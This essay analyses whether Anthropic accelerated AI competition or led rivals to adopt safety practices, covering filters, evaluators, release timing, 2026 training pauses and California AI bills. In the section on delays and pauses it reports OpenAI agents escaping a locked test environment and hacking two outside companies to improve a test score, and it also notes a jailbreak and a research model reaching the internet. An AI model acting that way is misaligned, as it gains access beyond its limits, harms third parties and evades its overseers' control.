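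Anthropic also had stronger evidence of risk to justify strictness than in 2025, when it activated ASL-3 as a precaution. It now wrote that Fable 5 could outperform experts at some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant help. Amodei added in his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, that trials had given concerning results and that the company had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons.

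If customers leave for more permissive competitors, the safeguard costs Anthropic revenue. That makes it better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than another published policy, but the lost business counts against the idea that the market rewards safety. Competitors would be gaining customers by not matching the safeguard, which fits the situation Askell and colleagues describe, where a company gains from being less careful while its rival is careful.

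Amodei expects pressure on rivals to come from recruits as well as customers. In his November 2026 essay, he writes that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. He doesn't name the practices. For this pressure to make a rival match Anthropic's biology safeguards, the rival would have to value the recruits more than the laboratories and drug companies it could win as customers by being more permissive.

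A more permissive product isn't always a less safe one, however. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users ask a million harmless biology questions and a hundred dangerous ones. A broad filter blocks 400,000 of the harmless questions and 99 of the dangerous ones, while a narrower filter blocks 60,000 and 95. Customers would quickly notice the 340,000 extra answers, but only a skilled tester would discover that five dangerous questions get through instead of one. A rival with a better classifier might block fewer harmless questions and also let fewer dangerous ones through, in which case it would deserve to win the customers.

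Developers can also be more permissive with people they have checked. According to OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company announced in June 2025 that it was working on ways to give vetted institutions its most helpful models for biology, and in April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind for biological research and drug discovery. Anthropic has since started its own program, which verifies life scientists and gives them looser filters. OpenAI seems to have acted first, and both companies had the same commercial reason to offer this access.

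OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card shows that the company applied the High protections it had used for ChatGPT agent to its next main model as well. This is a modest success, because OpenAI could easily have treated ChatGPT agent as a special case. There is no sign that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI ever accepted a near-total block on biology to release a model, as Anthropic did. Companies across the industry came to use biological filters in 2025, but in 2026 they seem to have begun to differ on how much business to give up for them.

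### Cyber safeguards and the White House

Anthropic has less claim to have gone first on protection against hacking. Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered Google's early warning for cyberattacks in 2025, and by August Google DeepMind had deployed protections and was testing more often. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's disclosure, reports that the same warning applied to a later model and that protections were still active. OpenAI was already monitoring for serious cyber misuse when it released o3. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* from SpaceXAI, xAI's successor, has a section on cyber capabilities and safeguards, but the section's heading doesn't show how strong the safeguards are.

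Anthropic made its largest effort in 2026, when it held back its Mythos models until stronger cyber safeguards were ready. In the month before it launched Fable 5, it doubled the number of people working on the problem by moving staff from other teams, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. In June, the White House imposed export controls that shut down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #173*. The administration cited a jailbreak of Fable that Amazon had reported to it. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier that interrupted harmless programming work more often.

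In this case, one of the strictest safeguards in the industry became stricter after a government had switched the product off, and every other developer saw it happen. If OpenAI or Google tightened its cyber filters in the following months, fear of the same treatment would explain the change at least as well as Anthropic's example. Cyber safeguards introduced after June 2026 are therefore weak evidence of whether the race to the top has worked.

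Chinese developers are a problem for any safeguard of this kind. Anthropic said in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matches Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If attackers can get the same help from that model with fewer obstacles, Anthropic's filter slows its own customers and only delays attackers. The delay can still be worthwhile if defenders use it to repair their software.

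### Evaluators inside Anthropic and safety cases at OpenAI

Anthropic's newest practice is to let outside evaluators work inside the company. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the announcement on September 12, and by November Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators. Outside testers normally have much less access. They get a model for a few weeks before launch and see only what the company chooses to share. When METR tested o3, for example, it had 15 days and a subset of OpenAI's own results. METR warned that outsiders can give only limited assurances by testing a finished model.

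This could have been an unusually clear test of whether rivals imitate Anthropic, which acted first, alone and at some risk of embarrassment. But 17 days later, on September 29, the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that, by Amodei's account, advocated similar steps across the industry. If Google admits evaluators next year, we won't know whether it was following Anthropic or the White House. The type of access may help us tell, since a yearly visit from an auditor could satisfy the accord, but matching Anthropic would require giving outsiders continuous access. It will also matter whether evaluators can publish unfavorable findings without the company's permission.

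OpenAI made a different change, which it described in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. It introduced safety cases, which are arguments from evidence that a model is safe enough for a particular use. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before release. It says these stricter requirements are slowing releases. But OpenAI had a scare in September, when one of its research models gained limited internet access, and that was reason enough to tighten its rules without a competitor's example. The idea of using safety cases also need not have come from Anthropic, because Google DeepMind had already based its Deep Think protections on an internal safety case.

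OpenAI's review before staff use may be stricter than anything Anthropic has promised. Calvin complained that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", a document it publishes alongside the RSP, has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI's reviews could therefore test whether Anthropic matches its rivals. If the reviews work, Anthropic's promise to try to match clearly better safeguards means it should adopt something like them or explain why they are not better.

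### Models used only inside companies

This comparison deals almost entirely with products that outsiders can buy, but the companies' strongest models are often unreleased. Employees and automated agents may use such a model for months to write code and do research, and outsiders can't tell which filters apply to it. Even a perfect filter on the public version offers no protection against an employee who has access to an unreleased model.

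Some internal versions of AI models have few protections by design. To test what o3 could do, OpenAI trained "helpful-only" copies that would comply with dangerous requests. Developers need such copies because they can't fully measure a model's abilities if it refuses to answer. But a stolen or misused copy would be far more dangerous than the released product, and the public can't find out how many copies exist or who can use them.

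Developers also have a good reason to withhold some details of the filters they do release, since a full description would help attackers. OpenAI says it withholds such details. But the same secrecy would hide a weak filter or a long list of exempted customers. Embedded evaluators could check for both, and could see how a company protects its internal models. For now they can do so at Anthropic, but comparing the companies would require embedded evaluators at OpenAI and Google too.

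## Release dates, delays and pauses: whether Anthropic sped up the race

If critics such as Shaya Zarkesh are right that Anthropic sped up the race, we should find that OpenAI and Google launched some models earlier than they had planned, cut the time for testing, or moved money and staff into areas where Anthropic was doing well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts the general point. He wrote in November 2026 that a leading company pulls others upward more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He didn't estimate by how much, and he thinks the company's record justifies the strategy anyway.

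Computing power and money probably can't explain the industry's pace by themselves. If they could, the claim that Anthropic sped up the race would be doubtful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said in December 2026 that people overestimate how much computing power goes into training Claude. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on Anthropic's disclosures, reports that most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer. Developers also use a lot of computing power on experiments, so hardware still matters. Money is a poor alternative explanation because Anthropic's success may have attracted some of it to the industry.

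Another test is whether rivals slow down when Anthropic does, but the result is easy to misread. If they slowed down too, defenders could say that Anthropic's restraint encourages restraint in others. They would also have to admit that rivals set their pace partly by Anthropic's, which is much of the argument that Anthropic sped up the race. If rivals carried on as before, Anthropic would seem to have little influence on their speed in either direction. The worst result for its defenders would be if rivals sped up in response to Anthropic speeding up, but didn't slow down when it slowed down.

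### The unreleased Claude of 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and set off a rush of investment and product launches. Anthropic began offering Claude more widely in March 2023, saying that the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. By holding Claude back until then, Anthropic gave up a chance at some of the attention and money that went to OpenAI.

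Some critics think the unreleased model had an effect anyway. One commenter on LessWrong believed that word of Claude's abilities had reached OpenAI's staff, and guessed, with only about 30% confidence, that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in large part because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration. Another commenter replied that we should distinguish degrees of acceleration. In this commenter's ranking, a company adds least to a race by building nothing, followed by building a model in complete secrecy, building one that competitors hear about, publicizing it with demonstrations, and releasing it to customers. On this scale, Anthropic's actions in 2022 were fairly mild, while OpenAI took the most provocative step by releasing ChatGPT. OpenAI's messages from that autumn could show whether Claude influenced ChatGPT.

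Amodei made a similar defense on a podcast in 2023. He said Anthropic had been relatively responsible because it had not caused the big acceleration around ChatGPT, and suggested that Google's reaction might have mattered ten times more than anything else. He said Anthropic did a lot to stay at the frontier once the situation had changed.

### Whether Anthropic promised not to advance the frontier

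In March 2024 Anthropic launched Claude 3 and advertised it as better than its competitors. This surprised many people who followed the company, because they thought it had promised to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, got that impression from a conversation with Amodei. Someone else who talked to Amodei in October 2022 remembered the policy as training models at or even beyond the frontier for safety research, but selling only the second-best ones and waiting for another company to release a better model before catching up.

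A leaked pitch to investors gave a different impression, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, since a company could train better models than its competitors while selling weaker ones, or could plan to stay ahead of new entrants while keeping pace with OpenAI. But someone deciding whether to invest in Anthropic or work there would have expected very different things depending on which account they heard.

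No one has produced a written promise. One employee said that, before joining, they had understood the strategy as thinking carefully about when to release models, not as a ban on advancing the state of the art. The RSP, published six months before Claude 3, also ties Anthropic's limits to its safeguards rather than to what competitors have released. Another commenter thought Anthropic had intended to avoid pushing the frontier but changed its mind around the time of ChatGPT. If so, Anthropic dropped a policy meant to prevent acceleration and didn't clearly tell the people who had relied on it.

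Critics of the Claude 3 launch argued that either the model was better than its competitors and Anthropic was pushing the frontier, or it wasn't and the advertising was misleading. Defenders answered that the model hardly advanced the frontier except on one test of graduate-level science questions, and that it did worse than a version of GPT-4 from November 2023.

Later measurements support the defenders on this narrow point. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude 3 Opus, the largest Claude 3 model, scores 126.6, and the original GPT-4, which was almost a year older, scores 125.8. The uncertainty range around each score is more than 12 points wide, so a 0.8-point difference doesn't show which model was better. But Claude 3 did end OpenAI's clear lead and give customers a real alternative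 to GPT-4, which could put pressure on OpenAI even if Claude 3 did nothing new.

### Coding agents and shorter tests

Programming tools provide a stronger case that Anthropic sped up the race. In February 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Code, which lets Claude edit and run programs from a command line, the plain text window that programmers use. OpenAI released a command-line coding agent in April, 51 days later, and Google released one in June. Because the command line is not an obvious choice for a product meant for a mass audience, its use by all three companies is better evidence of influence than similar headings in two safety frameworks.

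Other companies were already working toward coding agents, however. OpenAI had offered a model for writing code since 2021, and the startup Cognition had shown an autonomous coding agent in March 2024. Anthropic probably influenced the form of rival products and made their launch more urgent, but OpenAI and Google would probably have entered the market anyway. Launching even a few months earlier could matter, because AI developers use coding agents, unlike voice assistants, to build their next models.

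The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had begun giving testers days instead of months to examine new models, and that people involved blamed competitive pressure. We would expect this if Anthropic had sped up the race. But OpenAI was also competing with Google, Meta and xAI, and its o3 model, released that month, scored about five points higher than the best Claude model on Epoch AI's index. To blame Anthropic in particular, we would want evidence that testers lost time after a Claude launch, or that OpenAI's managers mentioned Claude when they set the schedule.

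### A before-and-after study of launches

Release dates are public, so anyone can check whether launches became more frequent. The table below uses dates and scores from Epoch AI's list. A release counts as a flagship if it scored higher than all the company's earlier releases. This rule leaves out cheap versions and includes some minor updates, but it keeps the person counting from choosing convenient models. The gap is the number of days since the company's previous flagship.

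| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Claude 2 (Jul 11) | GPT-4 (Mar 14) | None listed | 364 days (one gap) |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (Feb 29), 3.5 Sonnet (Jun 20), updated 3.5 Sonnet (Oct 22) | GPT-4 Turbo (Apr 9), GPT-4o (May 13), updated GPT-4o (Aug 6), o1-preview and o1-mini (Sep 12), o1 (Dec 17) | Gemini 1.0 Pro (Feb 15), 1.5 Pro (May 24) | 99 days (nine gaps) |
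| 2025 | 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 24), Opus 4 (May 22), Opus 4.1 (Aug 5), Sonnet 4.5 (Sep 29), Opus 4.5 (Nov 24) | o3 (Apr 16), o3-pro (Jun 10), GPT-5 (Aug 7), GPT-5 Pro (Oct 7), GPT-5.2 (Dec 11) | 2.0 Flash Thinking (Jan 21), 2.5 Pro (Apr 9), updated 2.5 Pro (Jun 17), 3 Pro (Nov 18) | 72 days (14 gaps) |

A few of these dates are for the version Epoch AI tested, not the first launch. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, first appeared in November 2023. Correcting these dates would change some of the gaps but not the overall drop in the median gap, from about a year to about ten weeks.

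A simple before-and-after study compares the gaps between OpenAI's releases before and after one event, such as the release of Claude 3. OpenAI took 364 days to get from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and another 392 days to get to GPT-4 Turbo, its next flagship in the list, which came out 40 days after Claude 3. The next nine gaps have a median of 61 days. A critic could use this to claim that Anthropic made OpenAI release models about six times as often.

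But almost any event from that spring gives the same result. If we instead use Meta's release of Llama 3 on April 18, 2024, and count from OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-4o, the median gap afterward is 63 days. Hardly anyone thinks Llama 3 made OpenAI hurry. The study shows that something changed in 2024, but it can't separate the effect of Anthropic's launch from the effect of Meta's, or of a technical advance that OpenAI had been working on for a year.

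The breakdown by company also gives the critics little support. OpenAI's median gap fell from 85 days in 2024 to 61 in 2025, and Anthropic's fell from 124 to 75. But Google's four gaps in 2025 have a median of 116 days, longer than its single gap of 99 days in 2024. If pressure from Anthropic was making everyone release models faster, Google's gaps should have shortened too, although a handful of gaps is weak evidence.

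Among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, a Claude model had the highest overall score in 2024 and 2025 only for the 40 days between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. An overall index may miss an advantage in programming, where Anthropic did well commercially. But before 2026, OpenAI and Google were rarely trying to catch up with a Claude model that was ahead overall.

Adding 2026 to the table would not help, because the companies' strongest models were often not for sale. Anthropic had a Mythos-class model by February but did not put one on general release until June 9. 机器之心 reported that at the beginning of December Anthropic had three more unreleased models, from August, September and November. A study of 2026 would have to use the dates when models finished training, which the companies have only begun to publish.

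A better design would compare markets where Anthropic competes with markets where it doesn't. Through 2025 Anthropic sold no image or video generators, so competition with Claude can't explain any speedup in OpenAI's and Google's releases of video models. If those companies sped up much more in programming than in video, that would support the claim that Anthropic sped up the race, provided programming hadn't simply become easier to improve.

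### How fast AI has improved, and why

Companies can also shorten the gaps by splitting the same progress into more launches, so it is better to measure progress by what models can do. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, and that length began growing about 40% faster in October 2024.

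The April 2024 speed-up came soon after Claude 3's release, which fits the critics' argument. But the blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, later separated the trend by company and found that only OpenAI's had sped up that year. Anthropic's sped up in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. To blame Anthropic for the first speed-up, a critic has to argue that it pushed OpenAI into an advance that Anthropic itself needed another year to match. This is possible, since a company can scare a competitor into doing something the company can't do itself. But in May 2023, before even Claude 2 was released, OpenAI had published research on rewarding models for each correct step of their reasoning.

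Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports a technical explanation. It fits eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tests how well each curve predicts later results. Progress accelerated on three of the measures. A pair of straight lines predicted those three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models began with a jump in capability and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, a set of programming puzzles that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools.

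The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices a task and receives rewards for success, works well in these fields because computers can check the answers automatically. It explains a good part of the acceleration, and because every developer could use it, it also explains why rivals turned to programming at about the same time. Competition may have led developers to use the method sooner, but nobody has measured that, and Anthropic was not OpenAI's only competitor.

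The more recent speed-up is harder to explain. METR studied Anthropic from the inside in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. nostalgebraist suggests, less dramatically, that Anthropic was getting the same boost from large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI had got in 2024.

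The acceleration claim is much more serious if METR is right, because Anthropic would then have helped popularize a tool that speeds up AI research. If Claude Code led rivals to release their coding agents earlier, each month gained would also have sped up their research. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic was catching up.

Outsiders can't check how fast Anthropic is moving because they can't see most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was withholding confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Withholding it is a sensible precaution for a company worried about speeding up a race, and it protects trade secrets equally well.

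### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published another measure, the pretraining losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before it learns to reason or follow instructions. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. All 13 models were tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's own code.

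Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to these figures. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

The forum user gw thinks ordinary catching up by OpenAI could explain most of this (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, OpenAI would have had a backlog of ideas and computing power to use in quick succession. The break in the line would then mark the end of a long delay at one company, and could be explained without Anthropic or self-improving AI.

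The dates also rule out the claim that the Mythos announcement prompted OpenAI to start training Spud. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months, so OpenAI probably began training Spud around the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, could have prompted OpenAI to start, but so could Gemini 3 Pro, which came out six days earlier and scored about four points higher on Epoch AI's index.

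The fall in loss may not mean that finished models are improving seven times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Loss can also start falling faster without a matching change in capability scores. Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own index, MCI, has a break like the one in OpenAI's loss (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's hypothesis for this gap is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

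Progress has clearly sped up, at least twice by some measures, and each time there is a good technical explanation that doesn't involve Anthropic's influence on its rivals. These explanations don't rule out that Anthropic sped up the race, because they only explain how developers went faster, and the claim is partly about why they wanted to.

### Delays and pauses in 2026

In 2026 companies also began to slow down in public, which gives us events of the opposite kind to study.

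| Date in 2026 | Who | Step | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Keeps Mythos-class models off general release | Their hacking ability |
| June 4 | Anthropic | Calls for a globally coordinated way to pause | AI may soon build its successors |
| July | OpenAI | Pauses model training | Its agents had hacked other companies |
| July 28 | Employees of several developers | Ask the US government for tools to slow AI down | AI research may soon be automated |
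| August 18 | OpenAI | Announces a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning | A revision of its safety rules |
| September 12 | Anthropic | Amodei calls for slower progress | Risk prevention can't keep up |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet |
| September 28 | OpenAI | Shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, according to press reports | Poor results in alignment tests |
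| November 30 | Anthropic | Announces that it has delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

Holding Mythos back cost Anthropic over three months of general sales of its best model, longer than the median gap between flagships in 2025. Selected organizations could use it to find and repair flaws in their software. But the delay had two weaknesses as a measure against acceleration. First, Anthropic could still use the model for its own research. By June 4 Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Second, Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, which told every rival that such a model was possible. The commenters who argued about the unreleased Claude of 2022 had worried about this, because knowing that a method works can be a large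 part of what rivals need to reproduce it.

OpenAI didn't visibly slow down while Anthropic delayed Mythos. Spud dates from around the second month of the delay. This is only weak evidence for Holden Karnofsky's prediction that rivals carry on when a leading developer slows down, because OpenAI must have started Spud before it could have known about the delay.

The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is a different kind of evidence because it came from employees. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It doesn't ask for a pause now. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed within a day or so. The number later reached 1,386. The signers wrote that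 each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They are in a position to know, so we should take that pressure as established, but they didn't say how much of it comes from Anthropic.

OpenAI supported the letter, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording. In its own statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company was more cautious, placing the need to slow down "at some point in the future".

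OpenAI then did more than most people would have expected from that statement. It paused all or part of its training three times between July and October. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more than the pauses, because OpenAI had already paid to train the model and was due to release it in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The public waited perhaps a month or two longer for a better model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, but a company that cared only about speed would have released GPT-6.1.

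### What a six-week delay is worth

Anthropic's November decision is the year's only training delay that a company says it chose without an incident or a failed test. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

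The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was less impressed. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group suspects its model slightly underestimates this. The estimate is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, so its researchers can spend the six weeks finding better methods for the run that starts in January.

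Amodei and the forecasters can both be right, because they are measuring different things. A company that delays a release by six weeks can lose customers and its place in the race, even if the delay barely changes when the industry reaches a dangerous capability.

In an experiment that may matter more, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such rules would delay superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability.

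| Step | Lifland's estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| Waiting 14 days with every new model | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, 4 weeks until nearly all office work is | 37 days until superintelligence |
| Waiting 60 days or more with every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

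A wait that applies to every AI model adds up over several generations, unlike a single delay. But both sets of estimates come from versions of the same forecasting model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also depend on the waiting period staying in force for years, during which progress may not go as the forecasting model predicts.

These estimates are a problem for critics too. If postponing one large training run by six weeks changes so little, then persuading OpenAI to launch one product six weeks early may not have changed much either. Critics who dismiss Anthropic's delay as trivial would need to look for harm from Anthropic in something other than individual launch dates, such as the investment it attracted or the tools it gave researchers. Likewise, defenders can't call a six-week delay a major sacrifice for safety and also say that six weeks of acceleration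 would be harmless.

### Who followed whom

Anthropic has some claim to have led, since Axios describes it as the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a coordinated pause mechanism, and OpenAI endorsed something similar less than eight weeks later. But in between, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a test. Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced the company to pause training. We can believe him, because the incident was embarrassing and he had no obvious reason to cite it instead of Anthropic's example.

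The events of September show why dates alone can't establish that one lab influenced another. On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Rival leaders quickly agreed with him, which Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called a rare moment. Eight days later OpenAI paused its most important training because a research model had gained limited internet access, an incident Amodei's essay can't have caused. But if he had not just made slowing down respectable, OpenAI might have paused for a shorter time or said less about it.

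In the clearest case of one company responding to another, it was Anthropic that responded to OpenAI. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses and proposed that developers adopt common limits, each promising not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Twelve days later Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and wrote that he was "responding in kind". He praised loss as a research tool but warned of drawbacks in using it as a limit. One problem, which Lorica also describes, is that companies could respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

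OpenAI began this exchange, in which competitors tried to match each other's openness, as they should in a race to the top. Pachocki may have been responding to Amodei's call in September for companies and governments to govern the pace of AI together. Even so, the industry in late 2026 is hard to describe as Anthropic leading and everyone else following.

Incidents explain more of the year's restraint than imitation of Anthropic does. OpenAI paused in July and September after failures in its own systems, and it shelved GPT-6.1 after bad test results. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and every frontier developer could see that for itself. Anthropic most plausibly influenced what companies were willing to say, since OpenAI had less to lose by supporting a coordinated slowdown after a competitor had proposed one.

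Anthropic also didn't stop when OpenAI did. Its unreleased models from August and September date from the months when OpenAI was pausing. This doesn't prove bad faith, because OpenAI's pauses were short and a developer can't abandon a training run every time a competitor has an accident. But Karnofsky's prediction seems to apply to Anthropic, his employer, too. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is running a race to superintelligence and a race to the top at once, and that it draws its rivals into both.

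Anthropic's pretraining delay is a better test than anything earlier in the year, because no accident prompted it and the company announced it before it was over. If OpenAI or Google postpones a large training run before the end of January, with no accident or government order to explain it, that would be the first good evidence that Anthropic can slow its rivals down. If one of them starts a run early instead, Karnofsky will have been right about them. To tell whether a run was late or early, outsiders would need the companies to publish their planned start dates, and so far only Anthropic has done that.

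## Laws and lobbying: whether voluntary practice became binding rules

A developer can cancel a voluntary delay or rewrite a safety framework whenever it likes, so Anthropic hoped from the start that lawmakers would eventually make such practices mandatory. One company would try out a practice and learn what it took to carry out, and its rivals would adopt something similar. Legislators with no experience of regulating AI could then require companies that would never have volunteered to do what the better developers were already doing.

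If voluntary practice became binding rules, the laws should contain ideas from the frameworks, such as capability thresholds that trigger safeguards, and the people who drafted the laws should give the frameworks some credit. The laws should also be stronger than they would have been without Anthropic. That is much harder to establish, because a company can publicly praise a bill while privately asking for parts of it to be cut.

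### California's first attempt

In 2024 California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. It would have required developers of very expensive models to write safety protocols much like the RSP, with enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. The state could have sued a developer whose protocol fell short, even if nobody had been hurt.

Anthropic wrote in July 2024 that it would support the bill if the legislature amended it. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of deciding in advance which precautions they should take, and it opposed a new agency with the power to set and enforce safety requirements. Anthropic based part of its argument on the RSP, which it had spent months drafting. It still found "many ambiguities" when it first applied the policy to a product, so it thought the field was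 too young for the state to write rules.

That argument was awkward for a company that wanted its policy to lead to laws, because a voluntary trial is supposed to make regulation easier, and Anthropic was using the results of its trial as a reason to wait. But the ambiguities were real, and because of them the company later could not tell whether its models had crossed its thresholds.

The legislature made most of the changes Anthropic requested. Anthropic's critics count five of the nine requests as met in full and three in part. On August 21, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits of the new version "likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic was not certain of this, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

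In December 2026, Amodei defended this record in a long reply to a critic, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He thinks the original bill could never have become law, because it needed at least one big AI company to be neutral and they all hated it. He describes spending hours a day on the bill for several weeks, drafting alternative versions and trying to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. He later phoned the governor to repeat Anthropic's position. He also blames safety advocates for promoting a bill that was too strong and making it partisan, which he believes helped build the anti-regulation coalition of the next two years.

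Critics say Anthropic tried to weaken or even kill the bill, and gave it lukewarm support only because its staff objected. Some of these claims come from unnamed people, but others are on the record. Anthropic proposed amendments that touched on the work of every committee in the legislature, which would have given each committee another chance to stop the bill. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called this "a cynical procedural move". Critics also say Anthropic lobbied against a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, which hardly affected Anthropic but did affect Amazon, one of its largest investors.

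Both sides agree that Anthropic asked for large cuts to the bill, got most of them and then offered cautious support. They disagree about whether a stronger bill could have passed. Newsom vetoed even the weaker version, which fits Amodei's view that the politics were worse than advocates thought, but also means the cuts did not get California a law.

### SB 53 and who weakened it

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations, and Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their report. The bill became law in September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns.

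The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has much in common with the voluntary frameworks. A developer must explain how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it uses the results to choose safeguards, and how it protects the weights. It may use several tiers of thresholds, as Anthropic did with its ASLs. The legislature also found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as an industry best practice. Anthropic's account depends on drafters crediting the company. This finding comes close, but it credits the major developers collectively, and the law would probably look much the same if METR or OpenAI had written the first framework.

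Anthropic was the first large AI company to back SB 53, according to KQED. In its endorsement of September 8, Anthropic (2025) said that the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier developers already followed. The company warned that without the law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete.

By then the bill was much weaker than before. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis, lists what legislators had changed:

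| Provision | Earlier version of SB 53 | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Dropped |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
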